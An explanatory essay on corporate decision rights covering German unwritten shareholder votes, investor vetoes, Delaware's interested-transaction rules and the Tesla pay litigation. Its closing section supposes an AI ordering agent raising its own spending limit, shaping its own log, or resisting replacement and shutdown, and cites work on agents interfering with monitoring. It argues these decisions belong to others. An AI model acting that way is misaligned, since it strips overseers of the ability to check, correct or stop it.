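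The shareholder sued in December 2021 and won in the lower court. Schulz and Pikulska report that the Cologne Higher Regional Court reversed that decision in June 2025. It held that the shareholder should have challenged the December 2020 authority promptly after the plans became public in July, with one month as a guide. Because that authority was now final, the court did not decide whether it had needed a vote. Schulz and Pikulska find the ruling on timing questionable, since a shareholder who demands a meeting gives the managers little reason to think it will not object. The shareholder has appealed to the Federal Court of Justice.

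### Delisting

The court also created, and later abolished, a shareholder vote that no statute required. In *Macrotron* (2002), it held that a company could not leave the stock exchange unless its shareholders approved by a simple majority and the company or its main shareholder offered to buy out the minority. It reasoned that the ability to sell a share easily was part of the owner's constitutionally protected property. It did not rely on mediatisation, because delisting does not change voting rights.

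The Federal Constitutional Court rejected that reasoning in 2012 but left the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) free to keep the requirements on other grounds. *Beschluss II ZB 26/12* (Bundesgerichtshof, 2013), known as *Frosta* after the frozen-food company involved, dropped them, holding that a delisting needs neither a shareholder vote nor a buyout offer. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2013) welcomed the greater certainty, described the old rules as complex and costly, and expected more companies to delist.

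Kaetzler (2015) reported rumours that the legislature would respond. Later in 2015, the legislature required a cash offer to shareholders, normally at no less than the average share price over the previous six months, but it did not bring back the vote.

Restoring the offer rather than the vote seems right, because a majority shareholder who wants a delisting can win a simple majority vote, whereas an offer gives the minority a way out. *Macrotron* also shows that an unwritten rule can appear and disappear suddenly. Someone who bought shares in 2012 relying on that rule had no protection by the end of 2013.

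### Why Delaware has no equivalent

Delaware shareholders vote where the statute, the charter or some other written rule requires it, and the courts do not add votes for other decisions that seem fundamental. The *Holzmüller* transfer would not need a shareholder vote because it was made to a wholly owned subsidiary, though a later sale of the port by that subsidiary might need one. If the subsidiary issued shares to outsiders, the parent's shareholders would probably have no vote, so Delaware has not completely closed the gap.

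Delaware has less need to require shareholder votes beyond those in its statute, partly because companies can add their own in their charters. A charter could, for example, require a vote before any large subsidiary issues shares. German companies may depart from the Stock Corporation Act only where the Act allows it, so their shareholders cannot simply add a vote that the Act leaves out.

Delaware shareholders can also sue directors for disloyalty or gross carelessness, as the investors did in *Hatteras*. In *Holzmüller*, the German court concluded that the conditions for bringing damages claims were too strict for shareholders to rely on such claims for protection. German shareholders also cannot dismiss the managers directly, because only the supervisory board has that power. The unwritten vote therefore makes up for weaknesses elsewhere in German law, and a system with stronger remedies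 would gain less from copying it.

### What a catch-all clause needs

The German experience suggests that an unwritten category does little to protect anyone. The 1982 court predicted almost exactly what later happened at Biofrontera, and the shareholder has still not had a final ruling on whether there should have been a vote. The drawbacks are easier to see. *Holzmüller* has influenced "the course of countless shareholders' meetings", according to *Corporate Groups Competences of the Shareholders Meeting and Minority Protection*. Managers who are unsure can ask for a vote to be safe, but this takes time and gives opponents a resolution to challenge, as the gelatine producer found.

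Still, much of the trouble came from the way the courts framed the rule, and a catch-all clause can be framed better. The test in *Holzmüller* was whether a decision cut too deeply into shareholders' rights, but the court didn't say what to compare it with. *Gelatine* made the comparison a charter amendment. A clause for the bakery chain could require the owners' approval for "any action that leaves the owners in nearly the same position as a decision on this list". Moving the shops into a subsidiary and selling most of its shares to an outsider would then need approval, because the result is close to a sale of the shops. A licence-and-hire deal that left a start-up with its patents but no engineers would probably need approval too. The bread factory would not, because nothing on Delaware's list resembles it.

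The threshold also has to be high. At 80%, managers can transfer a division with 30% of revenue without calling a lawyer, and only a few transactions are close enough to the threshold to cause doubt. At 40%, many more would be, and the catch-all would start to replace the list. A high threshold lets some harmful decisions through, but owners can add any kind they foresee to the list, with its own threshold.

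Even a precise clause works poorly if the person who wants to make the decision also judges whether the clause applies. The Hamburg managers decided that they did not need to ask for a vote, and the final judgment came more than nine years after the transfer. The missing vote did not undo the deal, so the ruling was too late to matter much for the port. An independent director or an outside arbitrator could decide whether the clause applies within days, before anyone signs.

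The person who judges whether a decision needs approval has to hear about it first, and Biofrontera's shareholders learned of the crucial step seven months late. The threshold for reporting a decision should therefore be lower than the threshold for approval. The bakery's managers, for example, might have to report any transaction involving 40% of the business, then wait a week while the independent director decides whether it needs the owners' consent.

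## Vetoes that investors negotiate

A minority investor can lose every vote that the company statute provides. Suppose a venture capital fund pays the bakery chain $10 million for 250,000 new preferred shares, which carry 20% of the votes. If someone buys the company, the fund gets its $10 million back before the ordinary shareholders receive anything. The other shareholders can still choose the whole board and approve a merger without the fund.

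The fund can also lose most of its money without anyone changing the terms of its shares. Suppose the chain later issues another class of preferred shares, which is paid first and has a claim to $30 million. A buyer then pays $32 million for the company. The newer investors take $30 million and the fund gets $2 million. The fund would have done just as badly if the chain had borrowed the $30 million from a bank.

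Before it invests, a fund asks for a list of actions that the company may not take without the fund's consent. American lawyers call the items on this list protective provisions, and the usual term in joint-venture agreements is reserved matters. Investors negotiate these lists for themselves, so the lists are a useful test of the idea that owners should decide whatever changes the terms of their investment or ends the business.

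### The model charter's list

The September 2023 edition of NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the trade body's template charter, requires the preferred shareholders' consent for ten kinds of action. NVCA revised the charter in October 2025, but Foley & Lardner's guide to the revision mentions no change to the vetoes. Several items are optional, and the parties fill in the amounts. The items address five main risks.

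**New share classes.** The company needs the investors' consent to create or issue shares unless they rank below the existing preferred shares. Investors can also veto amendments to the charter and bylaws, but that veto might not have protected the fund in the example. The drafters explain that under Delaware law, creating a class that ranks ahead of an existing one generally does not count as an adverse change to the existing class. Optional wording also requires consent for promises to issue shares, which covers loans that later convert into shares.

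**Dilution.** The company needs consent to raise the number of shares it may issue and, if the parties choose, to create a share plan for employees. If the chain gave its managers 250,000 new shares, the fund's 20% of the votes would fall to 16.7%. A related item stops the company from paying cash to other shareholders through dividends or buybacks, though it may still buy back a departing employee's shares for no more than the employee paid.

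**Debt.** The company needs the investors' consent to borrow above an agreed amount or to pledge assets to a lender. The parties can exempt routine items such as equipment leases. The veto fills a gap in Delaware law, which doesn't itself require shareholders to approve a mortgage of the company's assets.

The company needs the investors' consent to dissolve, merge or sell substantially all its assets. It also needs their consent before a subsidiary issues shares or sells substantially all of the subsidiary's assets. An investor with this clause could have blocked a share issue by the port subsidiary in *Holzmüller*.

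An optional veto covers changes to the number of directors. If the fund elects one of five directors, adding four more would nearly halve its influence on the board.

The template's drafters deliberately left out a "no impairment" clause, a catch-all that bars a company from getting around the charter's specific terms, because they thought its vagueness would encourage disgruntled minority investors to sue. Instead, the vetoes apply whether the company acts directly or indirectly, by merger or otherwise, much like the veto in *Avatex*.

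Most of the ten items fit the principle fairly well if an investor's priority for payment counts as one of the terms of the investment. The chain would not need consent for the bread factory if it paid with its own cash. It would need consent for the $80 million purchase, but only because it would borrow most of the price.

Vetoes like these are probably present in most American venture deals, although the evidence is indirect. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2025) reports that most transactions use documents based on NVCA's forms. Most of the vetoes in the NVCA charter are included unless someone removes them. This evidence doesn't show how many companies negotiate a veto away, or how often investors refuse consent.

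### Joint ventures and deadlock

A joint venture is a business that two or more companies own together. Suppose the bakery chain and a flour miller each own half of a company that makes frozen dough. Their reserved matters typically include the items above, as well as the annual budget, the business plan, the appointment of the chief executive and finance chief, and contracts between the venture and either owner.

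The owners want this much control because the venture affects their own businesses. The budget sets how much cash each must put in, and perhaps how much flour the venture buys from the miller. The chief executive might favour the owner he used to work for. Venture capital investors usually leave budget approval to the board. Under NVCA's *Model IRA* (2025), a template for investors' rights agreements, the board approves the annual budget and the larger investors receive a copy.

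Investors' veto lists differ partly because of local custom. In *Fundraising 101*, the Singapore lawyers Lee, Lim and Isa include senior appointments, changes of business line and litigation among the common reserved matters in venture investments. They find that lists in Southeast Asia tend to be longer than American ones, perhaps because fewer founders in the region have built a company before.

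When two owners each have a veto and cannot agree, they are deadlocked. Often this does little harm. If the miller vetoes a second dough factory, the venture carries on with one. But the venture cannot operate for long without a budget or a chief executive, so a well-drafted agreement sets out what happens until the owners agree. For example, last year's budget might continue, adjusted for inflation.

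Agreements usually start with the mildest remedy for a deadlock. The dispute goes to the two owners' chief executives, who have perhaps a month to settle it, and then to a mediator if they fail. An independent expert can decide a narrow question, such as the value of equipment, but is less suited to deciding whether the venture should expand into France. Giving the chair a casting vote would end any deadlock, but would also give control to whichever owner appoints the chair.

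If none of this works, one owner may have to leave. The agreement can give one owner an option to buy the other's half at an independent valuation. It can also contain a "Russian roulette" clause, under which one owner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at that price. In a "Texas shoot-out", both submit sealed bids and the higher bidder buys the other out. The last resort is to wind up the venture.

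Russian roulette is fair only if both owners can afford to buy, because only then does an owner who names too low a price risk having to sell at it. Suppose each half of the dough company is worth $10 million, and the chain knows that the miller cannot raise any money this year. The chain can name $7 million, and the miller has to sell for $3 million less than its half is worth. An owner who expects to be the poorer one is better off asking for a valuation instead, or at least for several months to find the money.

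### The Goosehead agreement

Some listed companies also give vetoes to favoured shareholders. Goosehead, an American insurance business, sold shares to the public in 2018. Its founders, Mark and Robyn Jones, and the other existing owners signed an agreement with the new listed company. Vice Chancellor Laster's opinion in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (2026) quotes the list. The company needed the group's approval for:

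- a merger, a sale of substantially all its assets, or any purchase or sale of an asset for more than 15% of total assets
- a share issue for more than $50 million, except under an approved employee plan
- any amendment to the charter or bylaws
- a material new line of business
- a change in the size of the board
- hiring, dismissing or paying any of five senior officers, or taking other significant decisions about them

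The last item covered any commitment to do one of these things. The group could also choose the nominees for most of the board seats.

The rights last until the group owns less than 10% of the shares. It had a majority of the votes just after the listing and has since sold enough shares to lose that majority, but it still has the same vetoes. Suppose the group owned 60% and blocked a sale that would bring shareholders an extra $100 million in total. It would lose $60 million. At 10% it would lose $10 million, so jobs and influence for the family could more easily outweigh the loss.

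In September 2022 the company made the founders' thirty-year-old son its finance chief. The shares fell by more than 21% in one day, a loss of over $243 million in market value. Under the agreement, the board could not replace the son without the approval of a group that included his parents. A shareholder then sued, arguing that the vetoes illegally took away the board's power.

In the settlement, the group gave up its veto over hiring and dismissing the senior officers but kept a say in their pay. Its veto over bylaws now covers only amendments that the board initiates, and its veto over new business lines no longer covers those similar or related to Goosehead's existing business. The 15% and $50 million thresholds stayed the same.

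The settlement also added an exception to every veto. The board may act without the group's approval if it reasonably determines that doing so is necessary to comply with its fiduciary duties. It must normally first notify the group and let it speak at a board meeting. Laster approved the settlement in June 2026 but pointed out that the exception is narrow, because the group can challenge in court whether the board's decision was reasonable and whether acting was necessary. A cautious board may therefore still prefer to ask for the group's approval.

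Laster had dealt with two similar agreements in 2024. *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc* concerned another insurance business, whose founder's group had sold shares, reducing its votes from about 70% to 23%. *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* concerned a software company in which two private equity firms held about 62%.

| Action that needed consent | Goosehead, before the settlement | BRP | N-able |
|---|---|---|---|
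| Buying assets | Above 15% of total assets | Above 5% of total assets | Above $150 million |
| Selling assets | Above 15% of total assets | Above 5% of total assets | Above $300 million |
| Borrowing | Not listed | Above 10% of total assets | Above $300 million |
| Senior officers | Hiring, dismissal and pay of five officers | The same for all senior managers and key employees | Hiring and dismissal of the chief executive |
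| Vetoes end when the holders own less than | 10% | 10% | 30% |

BRP's list also covered capital spending above 5% of total assets. The bakery chain has assets of $60 million, so under that rule its board would need consent to spend more than $3 million, and the $30 million factory would be far over the limit.

These lists do not fit the principle that explained Delaware's. Most large purchases and new finance chiefs neither change the terms of the investment nor end the business. One reason for the difference is that a statute has to work for a thousand scattered shareholders, whereas a single founder or fund can study a proposal and answer within days, so it is easier to ask them more often. The other reason is that these holders wanted to keep control of the companies while selling their shares in them, so their lists are weak evidence of what a passive investor needs for protection. Lee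 and colleagues similarly argue that founders who ask for vetoes can hardly claim to need protection as a minority, because they usually run the company already.

### When vetoes go too far

If investors hold enough vetoes, the board becomes an adviser. Delaware's test for this comes from *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a 1956 Court of Chancery decision. Section 141(a) gives the board the power to manage, and an arrangement outside the charter violates that section if it removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment on management matters.

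*West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024) applied the test to an investment bank. The day before its shares began trading, the bank agreed that its board would get written consent from the founder, Ken Moelis, before taking any of eighteen kinds of action.

The company argued that every contract limits a board. A bakery that promises to buy all its flour from one miller cannot buy from another, and a lender can forbid dividends until the borrower repays the loan. If those contracts are lawful, the company said, no court can state a rule that allows them but forbids this one.

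Laster replied that courts draw such lines all the time. He first asked whether the agreement was a commercial contract or an arrangement for governing the company. He treated it as a governance arrangement because it had no loan or supply deal behind it, the board could not terminate it, and its terms mostly bound the board rather than the company. He therefore applied *Abercrombie*. The eighteen requirements together covered nearly everything a board might do, so he held them invalid. He did not decide whether a shorter list would have been lawful.

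The company also argued that Moelis could only block decisions. Laster thought this made no difference, because directors who need one man's approval for everything are like managers who bring proposals to a board. Laster's argument is somewhat persuasive when the list of vetoes is long, but less so when it is short. For example, the bakery fund's veto over issuing senior shares leaves the directors free to run the bakeries.

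Oddly, under the ruling Moelis could have lawfully obtained most of the same rights through the charter or a special class of preferred shares. The law firm commentary on JD Supra therefore advised companies to consider moving important vetoes into their charters, and NVCA revised some of its forms.

It matters whether a veto is written into the company's charter or a separate contract. The charter is public, and amending it normally takes a shareholder vote, but a company and a favoured shareholder can sign or change a contract by themselves. Laster relied on this difference in the N-able case, when the company claimed that its charter had incorporated the agreement by mentioning it. He reasoned that if this worked, two parties could rewrite the charter in private and deprive the remaining shareholders of their vote.

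Within months, the legislature took the opposite view and added section 122(18) to the Delaware Code. In force since August 2024, the section lets a company promise its current or future shareholders that it will not take specified actions without their consent, despite section 141(a). A court will not enforce a term that conflicts with the charter, or one that would be illegal if it were in the charter. The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the challenge to the Moelis agreement had come too late, without deciding whether the vetoes had violated section 141(a).

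Supporters of the change could say that investors who buy shares in a new listing know about the vetoes and pay less for the shares. That is fair for agreements like those at Goosehead and Moelis, which were signed around the time of the listing. It does not apply to someone who bought shares in an ordinary company whose board signs such an agreement five years later. That shareholder has to rely on the fiduciary duties that bind the directors when they decide whether to sign.

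### Protection and hold-up

An investor with a veto can also demand payment for consenting, which economists call hold-up. Suppose the bakery chain is worth $50 million and a buyer offers $60 million. The fund, with its 20% stake, would gain $2 million from the sale, and the other shareholders would gain $8 million. The fund might refuse to consent unless the others hand over $5 million of their gain. They would still be $3 million better off than with no sale, so they might well pay.

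The threat is not fully credible, because the fund would lose its own $2 million by refusing. Several vetoes make the problem worse. If three investors each had a veto and held out for $4 million apiece, their demands would exceed the $10 million gain and the sale could collapse.

The same demand is reasonable if the decision harms the fund. In the first example, the senior share class cost the fund $8 million, so asking for compensation before agreeing to those shares uses the veto for its proper purpose. But a single clause can allow both uses, and the law seldom distinguishes between them. According to the notes to the NVCA charter, shareholders may generally use consent rights in their own economic interest, without any fiduciary duty to other shareholders.

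The lists depend on bargaining power as well as risk. According to Lee and colleagues, some founders tried to get vetoes of their own when money was plentiful in 2021 and 2022. When it became scarce in 2023 and 2024, some lead investors in young companies obtained long lists of vetoes that they could exercise alone. The companies' risk had not risen enough to explain the change, so common clauses are not always necessary.

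### Drafting choices

The safest vetoes protect the holder's own position, such as those over senior shares and changes to its voting rights. A veto over ordinary business gives the holder more leverage and prevents less harm. Lee and colleagues recommend precise wording, naming borrowing, mortgages and guarantees instead of "important debt-related matters". Lists of vetoes also go out of date. Investors added digital tokens after 2017, when companies began raising money by selling them, and the NVCA notes warn that managers could get around that veto by issuing tokens personally.

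A threshold set as a percentage of assets grows with the company, while a fixed sum, such as BRP's $10 million limit on share issues, becomes stricter as the company grows. Agreements often exempt ordinary business and anything in an approved budget. They also commonly exempt sales at or above a minimum price, which deals with hold-up quite directly. If the bakery fund's veto did not apply to a sale at $55 million or more, the fund could still block a sale below that price but could not charge for its consent to the $60 million one.

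Who must consent matters as much as how many decisions need consent. It is harder for one investor to block a decision that needs approval from a majority of the preferred shares than one that needs that investor's own approval, unless the investor owns the majority. Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* warns that lead investors sometimes ask for a threshold that must include their own vote, which gives each of them a veto. Drafters can also give a single investor a veto by accident. In a footnote to its investors' rights agreement, NVCA tells lawyers to check that a clause about registering shares for public sale does not let one investor block future share issues.

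The parties can also give the decision to directors whom the investors appoint. Those directors owe duties to the company and all its shareholders, so they have less freedom to demand a private payment. This is a sensible compromise for debt and employee share plans, where NVCA offers it as an option. It suits senior shares less well, because the fund needs someone who is free to put the fund's interests first. At BRP, the founder promised during the lawsuit to consent to anything that all eight independent directors approved. That protected the company from his self-interest, but he kept his veto if even one of the eight withheld approval.

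Finally, the agreement has to specify when the vetoes end. The NVCA charter ties them to a minimum number of preferred shares, and the listed companies used 10% or 30% of the common stock. A single cut-off for all the vetoes is convenient but rather crude. A veto over changes to the fund's own shares could last until the fund sells its last one, because it does little harm even when only a few are left. Once the fund has sold most of its stake, a veto over acquisitions or the choice of chief executive affects mainly other people's money, so it should end much earlier.

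## Decisions in which the manager has a personal stake

Most of the vetoes that investors negotiate depend on a transaction's size or type. Neither test is much use when the bakery chain's chief executive has the chain buy a $40,000 delivery van from his wife. The purchase is far too small for the board of a company with $60 million in assets to notice.

Suppose a manager who owns 1% of a company's shares has the company buy a van from his household for $40,000. If the van is worth $30,000, his household gains $10,000, while he bears only $100 of the overpayment as a shareholder. He therefore has a reason to pay more than the van is worth. When he buys from a stranger, he gains nothing by overpaying, so the owners can trust him to haggle.

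A decision is interested when the person making it stands to gain personally. The size of that gain relative to the manager's income matters much more than the size of the deal relative to the company. A gain of $10,000, for example, is most of a month's pay for a manager who earns $150,000 a year.

The remedy is also different. A $30 million factory goes to the board because so much is at stake. The chain's purchasing manager could judge the price of a van well enough, but she works for the man whose wife is selling it. The decision should go to someone who has no stake in it and doesn't depend on him, which in most companies means the outside directors.

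The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* applies the same idea to legal costs. When a shareholder sues a serving director or officer, the company may be able to cover the costs if he acted in good faith. Section 145 leaves that judgment to the directors who are not parties to the lawsuit, a committee of those directors, or the shareholders. An independent lawyer, who has no rank in the company, can also decide in a written opinion.

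### Delaware's three routes

Under the older common law, a court could set aside a deal between a company and its own director merely because the director had an interest in it. According to *Finding Safe Harbor* (Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler, 2020), Delaware adopted section 144 only to protect some of these deals from automatic challenge. Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) explains that the old section left courts to develop the fiduciary standards for such deals. Amendments in March 2025 turned the section into safe harbours that protect directors and officers from liability.

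Suppose one of the chain's five directors owns a warehouse that the chain wants to buy for $900,000. She has three ways to protect herself.

1. She discloses her interest and the other material facts, and a majority of the disinterested directors approve the purchase in good faith and without gross negligence. With four disinterested directors, she needs three votes. If three of the five directors owned the warehouse together, the decision would have to go to a committee of at least two directors without a stake.
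2. The disinterested shareholders approve the purchase by a majority of the votes they cast. They must have the relevant information and be free from coercion.
3. The purchase is fair to the company and its shareholders.

If she meets any of the three conditions, a court can't block the purchase or make her pay damages because of her interest.

A director is disinterested if she is not a party to the deal and has neither a material interest in it nor a material relationship with someone who has one. An interest is material if the benefit "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment". Nobody has to prove that her judgment was actually impaired. The same test applies to family, financial, professional and employment ties.

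The third route is the risky one because a judge may have to decide whether the deal was fair. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) describes the strictest form of review, called entire fairness, which requires the defendants to prove that both the price and the process were fair. Judges can seldom dismiss such a case early because fairness depends on the facts, so even directors who made a good deal may face years of litigation, which is much more expensive than getting approval from disinterested people first.

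### Controlling shareholders and the MFW conditions

Disinterested approval is harder to get when the party with the stake controls the company. Suppose a parent company owns 60% of the bakery chain and offers to buy the remaining 400,000 shares for $45 each. The parent benefits from a low price, and it also elects the chain's directors and can win any ordinary shareholder vote by itself.

Delaware's courts worked on this problem for three decades. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), they required anyone who stood on both sides of such a deal to prove its entire fairness. Later cases held that approval by an independent committee, or by a majority of the minority shareholders, shifted the burden of proof to the plaintiff. This helped defendants only a little, because the case would usually still go to trial.

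*Kahn v. M & F Worldwide Corp.* (2014), which lawyers call *MFW*, offered a larger one. If a controlling shareholder used both protections, the court would apply the lenient business judgment rule, and could dismiss a lawsuit at the start. There were six conditions:

- The controller made the deal conditional on both approvals.
- The committee was independent.
- It could choose its own advisers and refuse the deal for good.
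- It took proper care in negotiating the price.
- The minority shareholders had the information they needed.
- Nobody coerced them.

Approval by a committee of directors and approval by the minority shareholders serve different purposes. The committee can study the chain's forecasts and bargain for $50, which the scattered holders of 400,000 shares cannot do. But its directors may want to keep their seats, and the controller decides whether they do. Minority shareholders have no board seats to protect, but they can only accept or refuse the price the committee negotiated.

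*MFW* concerned a buyout. In 2024, *Match* held that a controller who wanted the lenient review also needed both approvals for other deals that gave it something the remaining shareholders didn't get. A parent that sold flour to the bakery chain would therefore have needed a committee's approval and a shareholder vote to avoid the risk of a fairness trial.

The legislature reversed this the following year.

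| | After *Match* (2024) | After the 2025 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Controller buys out the minority | Both approvals | Both approvals |
| Other deals with a controller | Both approvals | Either approval |
| Committee | Every member must be disinterested | The board must find every member disinterested, but approval by a majority of those whom the court considers disinterested is enough |
| When the deal must become conditional on a minority vote | Before serious bargaining | By the time shareholders receive it |
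| Who counts as a controller | A majority owner, or anyone who actually controls the company or the deal | A majority owner, someone who can choose most of the board, or someone with at least a third of the votes and equivalent power over the company |

If the parent company has to promise minority shareholders a vote before it starts bargaining, it can't offer the vote later in exchange for a lower price.

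There is a reasonable case for dropping the second approval in ordinary dealings. If the parent sells flour to the chain every month, the chain's shareholders would otherwise have to vote on every sale. A buyout ends the minority's investment, so it makes sense that the legislature kept both approvals there. Dropping the second approval is harder to justify for the large deals in between. A controller can now sell the company a business worth hundreds of millions with only a committee's approval, and the members of that committee may owe their seats to the controller.

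### The Clearway ruling

In *Clearway*, Clearway Energy bought an asset related to an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder. A committee that the board considered independent approved a price of $107 million, and the deal closed at $117 million. The minority shareholders did not vote on it. One of them, Thomas Rutledge, sued six weeks after the governor signed the amendments, claiming that the company had paid too much and that the new law was unconstitutional.

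Rutledge argued that the safe harbours illegally took away part of the Court of Chancery's power to remedy breaches of fiduciary duty. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in February 2026. It contrasted the amendments with an earlier statute that had tried to move some spouses' claims for financial support to another court, where the remedy was worse. Shareholders' claims stay in the Court of Chancery, which still decides whether a deal meets the conditions for a safe harbour. The legislature had changed only the rules the court applies, as it had when it let companies shield directors from damages for carelessness.

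Rutledge also objected that the amendments applied to deals made before they passed, except where a lawsuit was already pending on 17 February 2025. According to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*, the court answered that shareholders could still sue for breach of duty, under different standards and with different remedies. That right is of limited use to a shareholder who can no longer win under those standards.

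The decision was unanimous. Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advises companies on such deals, welcomes the "much needed certainty" in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*. But the court decided only whether the legislature could make this change, not whether one approval protects minority shareholders as well as two, or whether the wind asset was worth $117 million.

### The British rule for property deals

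Britain treats some decisions in which a director has a personal stake more strictly. Under section 190 of the Companies Act 2006, a company generally needs its members' approval before it buys a substantial non-cash asset from a director or sells one to them. The rule also covers people connected with a director, such as a spouse. Approval from disinterested directors is not enough.

Under the Act, an asset is "substantial" if it is worth more than £100,000, or more than £5,000 and also more than 10% of the company's net assets. For a bakery chain with net assets of £50 million, the limit is £100,000, so a director could sell it a £40,000 van without a members' vote. For a single bakery with net assets of £200,000, the limit is £20,000, so the same sale would need a vote. A director can't avoid the vote by selling five vans separately, because the Act adds together the values of assets sold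 in a series.

These thresholds are better understood as a way to save trouble than as a sign that size matters in an interested decision. Calling a meeting about a £500 desk would cost more than the desk. The £100,000 limit for a large company is tiny compared with the threshold Britain once used for ordinary deals, which was 25% of the company. Even in smaller deals, directors must declare their interest to the board.

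A British company can tell whether section 190 applies from a valuation and simple arithmetic, whereas in Delaware someone has to judge whether a friendship impairs a director's objectivity. But the British rule covers much less. It does not apply to services, loans of money (which have their own rules) or pay under a director's service contract. It also lets the director vote as a shareholder on his own deal, so if he owns 60% of the company, his votes alone are enough to approve it. Delaware's requirement for disinterested votes is better on this point.

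### Executive pay and the Tesla case

Executive pay is a hard case because a company can't avoid the conflict. The bakery chain can buy its van from somebody else, but it has to pay its chief executive, and all of the money goes to him. Courts also regard pay as ordinary business and usually defer to the board. Directors' own pay is even harder, because the Delaware Code lets the board set it and no director is disinterested when they decide what all of them will earn. Either the shareholders must approve the pay or the directors must prove it is fair.

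The best-known dispute is about Elon Musk's 2018 pay plan at Tesla. The plan offered him twelve blocks of share options, each covering 1% of Tesla's shares. He would earn a block each time Tesla's market value rose by another $50 billion and the company met a revenue or profit target. The plan was worth up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median plan at similar companies.

Tesla made Elon Musk's pay plan conditional on a shareholder vote that excluded his shares and his brother's. In March 2018, about 73% of the votes cast were in favour. A shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued anyway, and Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick (2024), in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al*, ordered the company to cancel the plan.

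She first had to decide whether Musk controlled Tesla. He owned only 21.9% of the shares, but he was also the chief executive, chairman and celebrated founder, had close ties with the directors, and dominated the negotiations. She concluded that he controlled the company at least for this decision. The defendants therefore had to prove that the plan was entirely fair, unless they could show that the shareholders had cast an informed vote.

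The defendants could not show that Tesla's shareholders were fully informed when they approved Musk's pay plan, because the proxy statement described key directors as independent and left out important details of how the board arrived at the plan. The chairman of the pay committee had known Musk for fifteen years. Another director in the working group had done business with him for over twenty years and regularly went on holiday with his family. The company's general counsel, who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

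Musk and the committee also hardly bargained. He proposed the plan's size and structure, and those terms stood until he lowered his own request six months later. The committee's chairman testified, "We were not on different sides of things."

Tesla's main defence was that the shareholders had given up about 6% of the company for $600 billion of growth. McCormick accepted that this sounded attractive. But Musk's existing shares gained more than $10 billion for every $50 billion that Tesla grew, and he had no intention of leaving. The board had never asked whether it needed the plan to keep him. This point seems the strongest in her opinion, because a disinterested negotiator would surely have asked.

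Tesla's board then resubmitted the plan to shareholders in April 2024 with the court's opinion attached, and a majority of the disinterested shares approved it in June, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Shareholder Democracy in Musk Salary Dispute* (2025), a press release from a group that supported Tesla's side in the case, reports 72% support.

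The second result was almost the same as the first, but the shareholders were answering a different question. In 2018, they were deciding whether to offer Musk the plan. By 2024, Tesla had already grown, and they were deciding whether to pay him for work he had done. Many people would answer those questions differently, so the similar results don't show that the missing facts made no difference.

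McCormick refused to change her decision, partly because Tesla had raised the new vote only after the trial. According to Stites & Harbison's *Second Time's No Charm*, she also reasoned that a shareholder vote can't by itself ratify a deal with a conflicted controller, because a controller can retaliate against the company or go around its board.

In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated Musk's pay plan. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025) gives two reasons. A court may cancel a deal only if it can put everyone back where they started, which was impossible here because Musk had already done the work. McCormick had also wrongly expected the defendants to propose a workable alternative to full cancellation.

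The justices had "varying views" on liability, according to O'Connell's *Current Month (December 2025)* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) explains that they did not decide whether the plan was fair or whether the second vote had ratified it. Tornetta received $1 in damages.

The 2025 amendments would probably change how a court approached the same plan today. Musk's 21.9% is below the one-third minimum, so he would not count as a controlling shareholder unless he could choose most of the board. The plan would then fall under the ordinary rule for officers and directors, which requires approval from either disinterested directors or informed shareholders. The law also presumes that a listed company's directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules. A plaintiff would need substantial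 and specific facts to rebut that presumption, although twenty years of business ties and family holidays might be enough.

### A personal stake for an AI agent

An AI agent has no salary to negotiate and no wife with a van to sell. But some of its decisions could still put it in a similar position. Suppose the bakery chain uses an agent to order ingredients, with a limit of $5,000 an order and a log that the purchasing manager reads. The agent would be deciding about itself, or for its maker, if it could:

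- raise its own spending limit or give itself access to another bank account
- choose what the log records, or how often somebody reads it
- renew its own subscription, reject a replacement or postpone being shut down
- buy other software from the company that made it.

These decisions may involve very little money. Raising the limit costs nothing, and a year's subscription may cost less than one delivery of flour.

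The purchase from the agent's maker is the simplest case. The maker has an ordinary financial interest in the sale, so the agent is like a purchasing manager who works for the flour miller. The chain should ask someone else to compare the products, whether or not the agent has interests of its own.

People disagree about whether an AI system can have interests. Some think it can't, because nothing goes well or badly for a computer program. On this view, an agent that recommends its own renewal too often is faulty, like a set of scales that reads too high. Under Section 144, it matters whether a director receives a benefit, but people who hold this view think "benefit" has no meaning when applied to software.

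The opposing view, that an AI agent can have a stake in a decision, has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on and keeping its access, so it may act to protect both, even if it feels nothing. The stronger version is that some AI systems might have experiences, now or later, and therefore interests in the full sense.

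Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI companies cannot guarantee that their agents pursue the goals their developers intended. An agent with the wrong goals could interfere with the monitoring and testing that people rely on to detect the problem.

The case for having someone else decide holds regardless of who is right. If two of a hundred ordering agents have a fault that makes them overestimate the demand for bread, those two will try to place unusually large orders, so they are more likely than the others to conclude that their $5,000 limit is too low. If every agent can raise its own limit, the faulty agents, which the owners most need to restrain, will tend to be the ones that raise it, even if none of them is selfish.

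An agent with poor judgment will probably also misjudge whether anyone should check its work. The conflict arises because the agent controls a check on itself. Delaware's test for directors is based on what would be expected to impair a director's objectivity, and it requires no proof of a bad motive. A rule for AI agents can also drop the requirement that the decision-maker stand to benefit.

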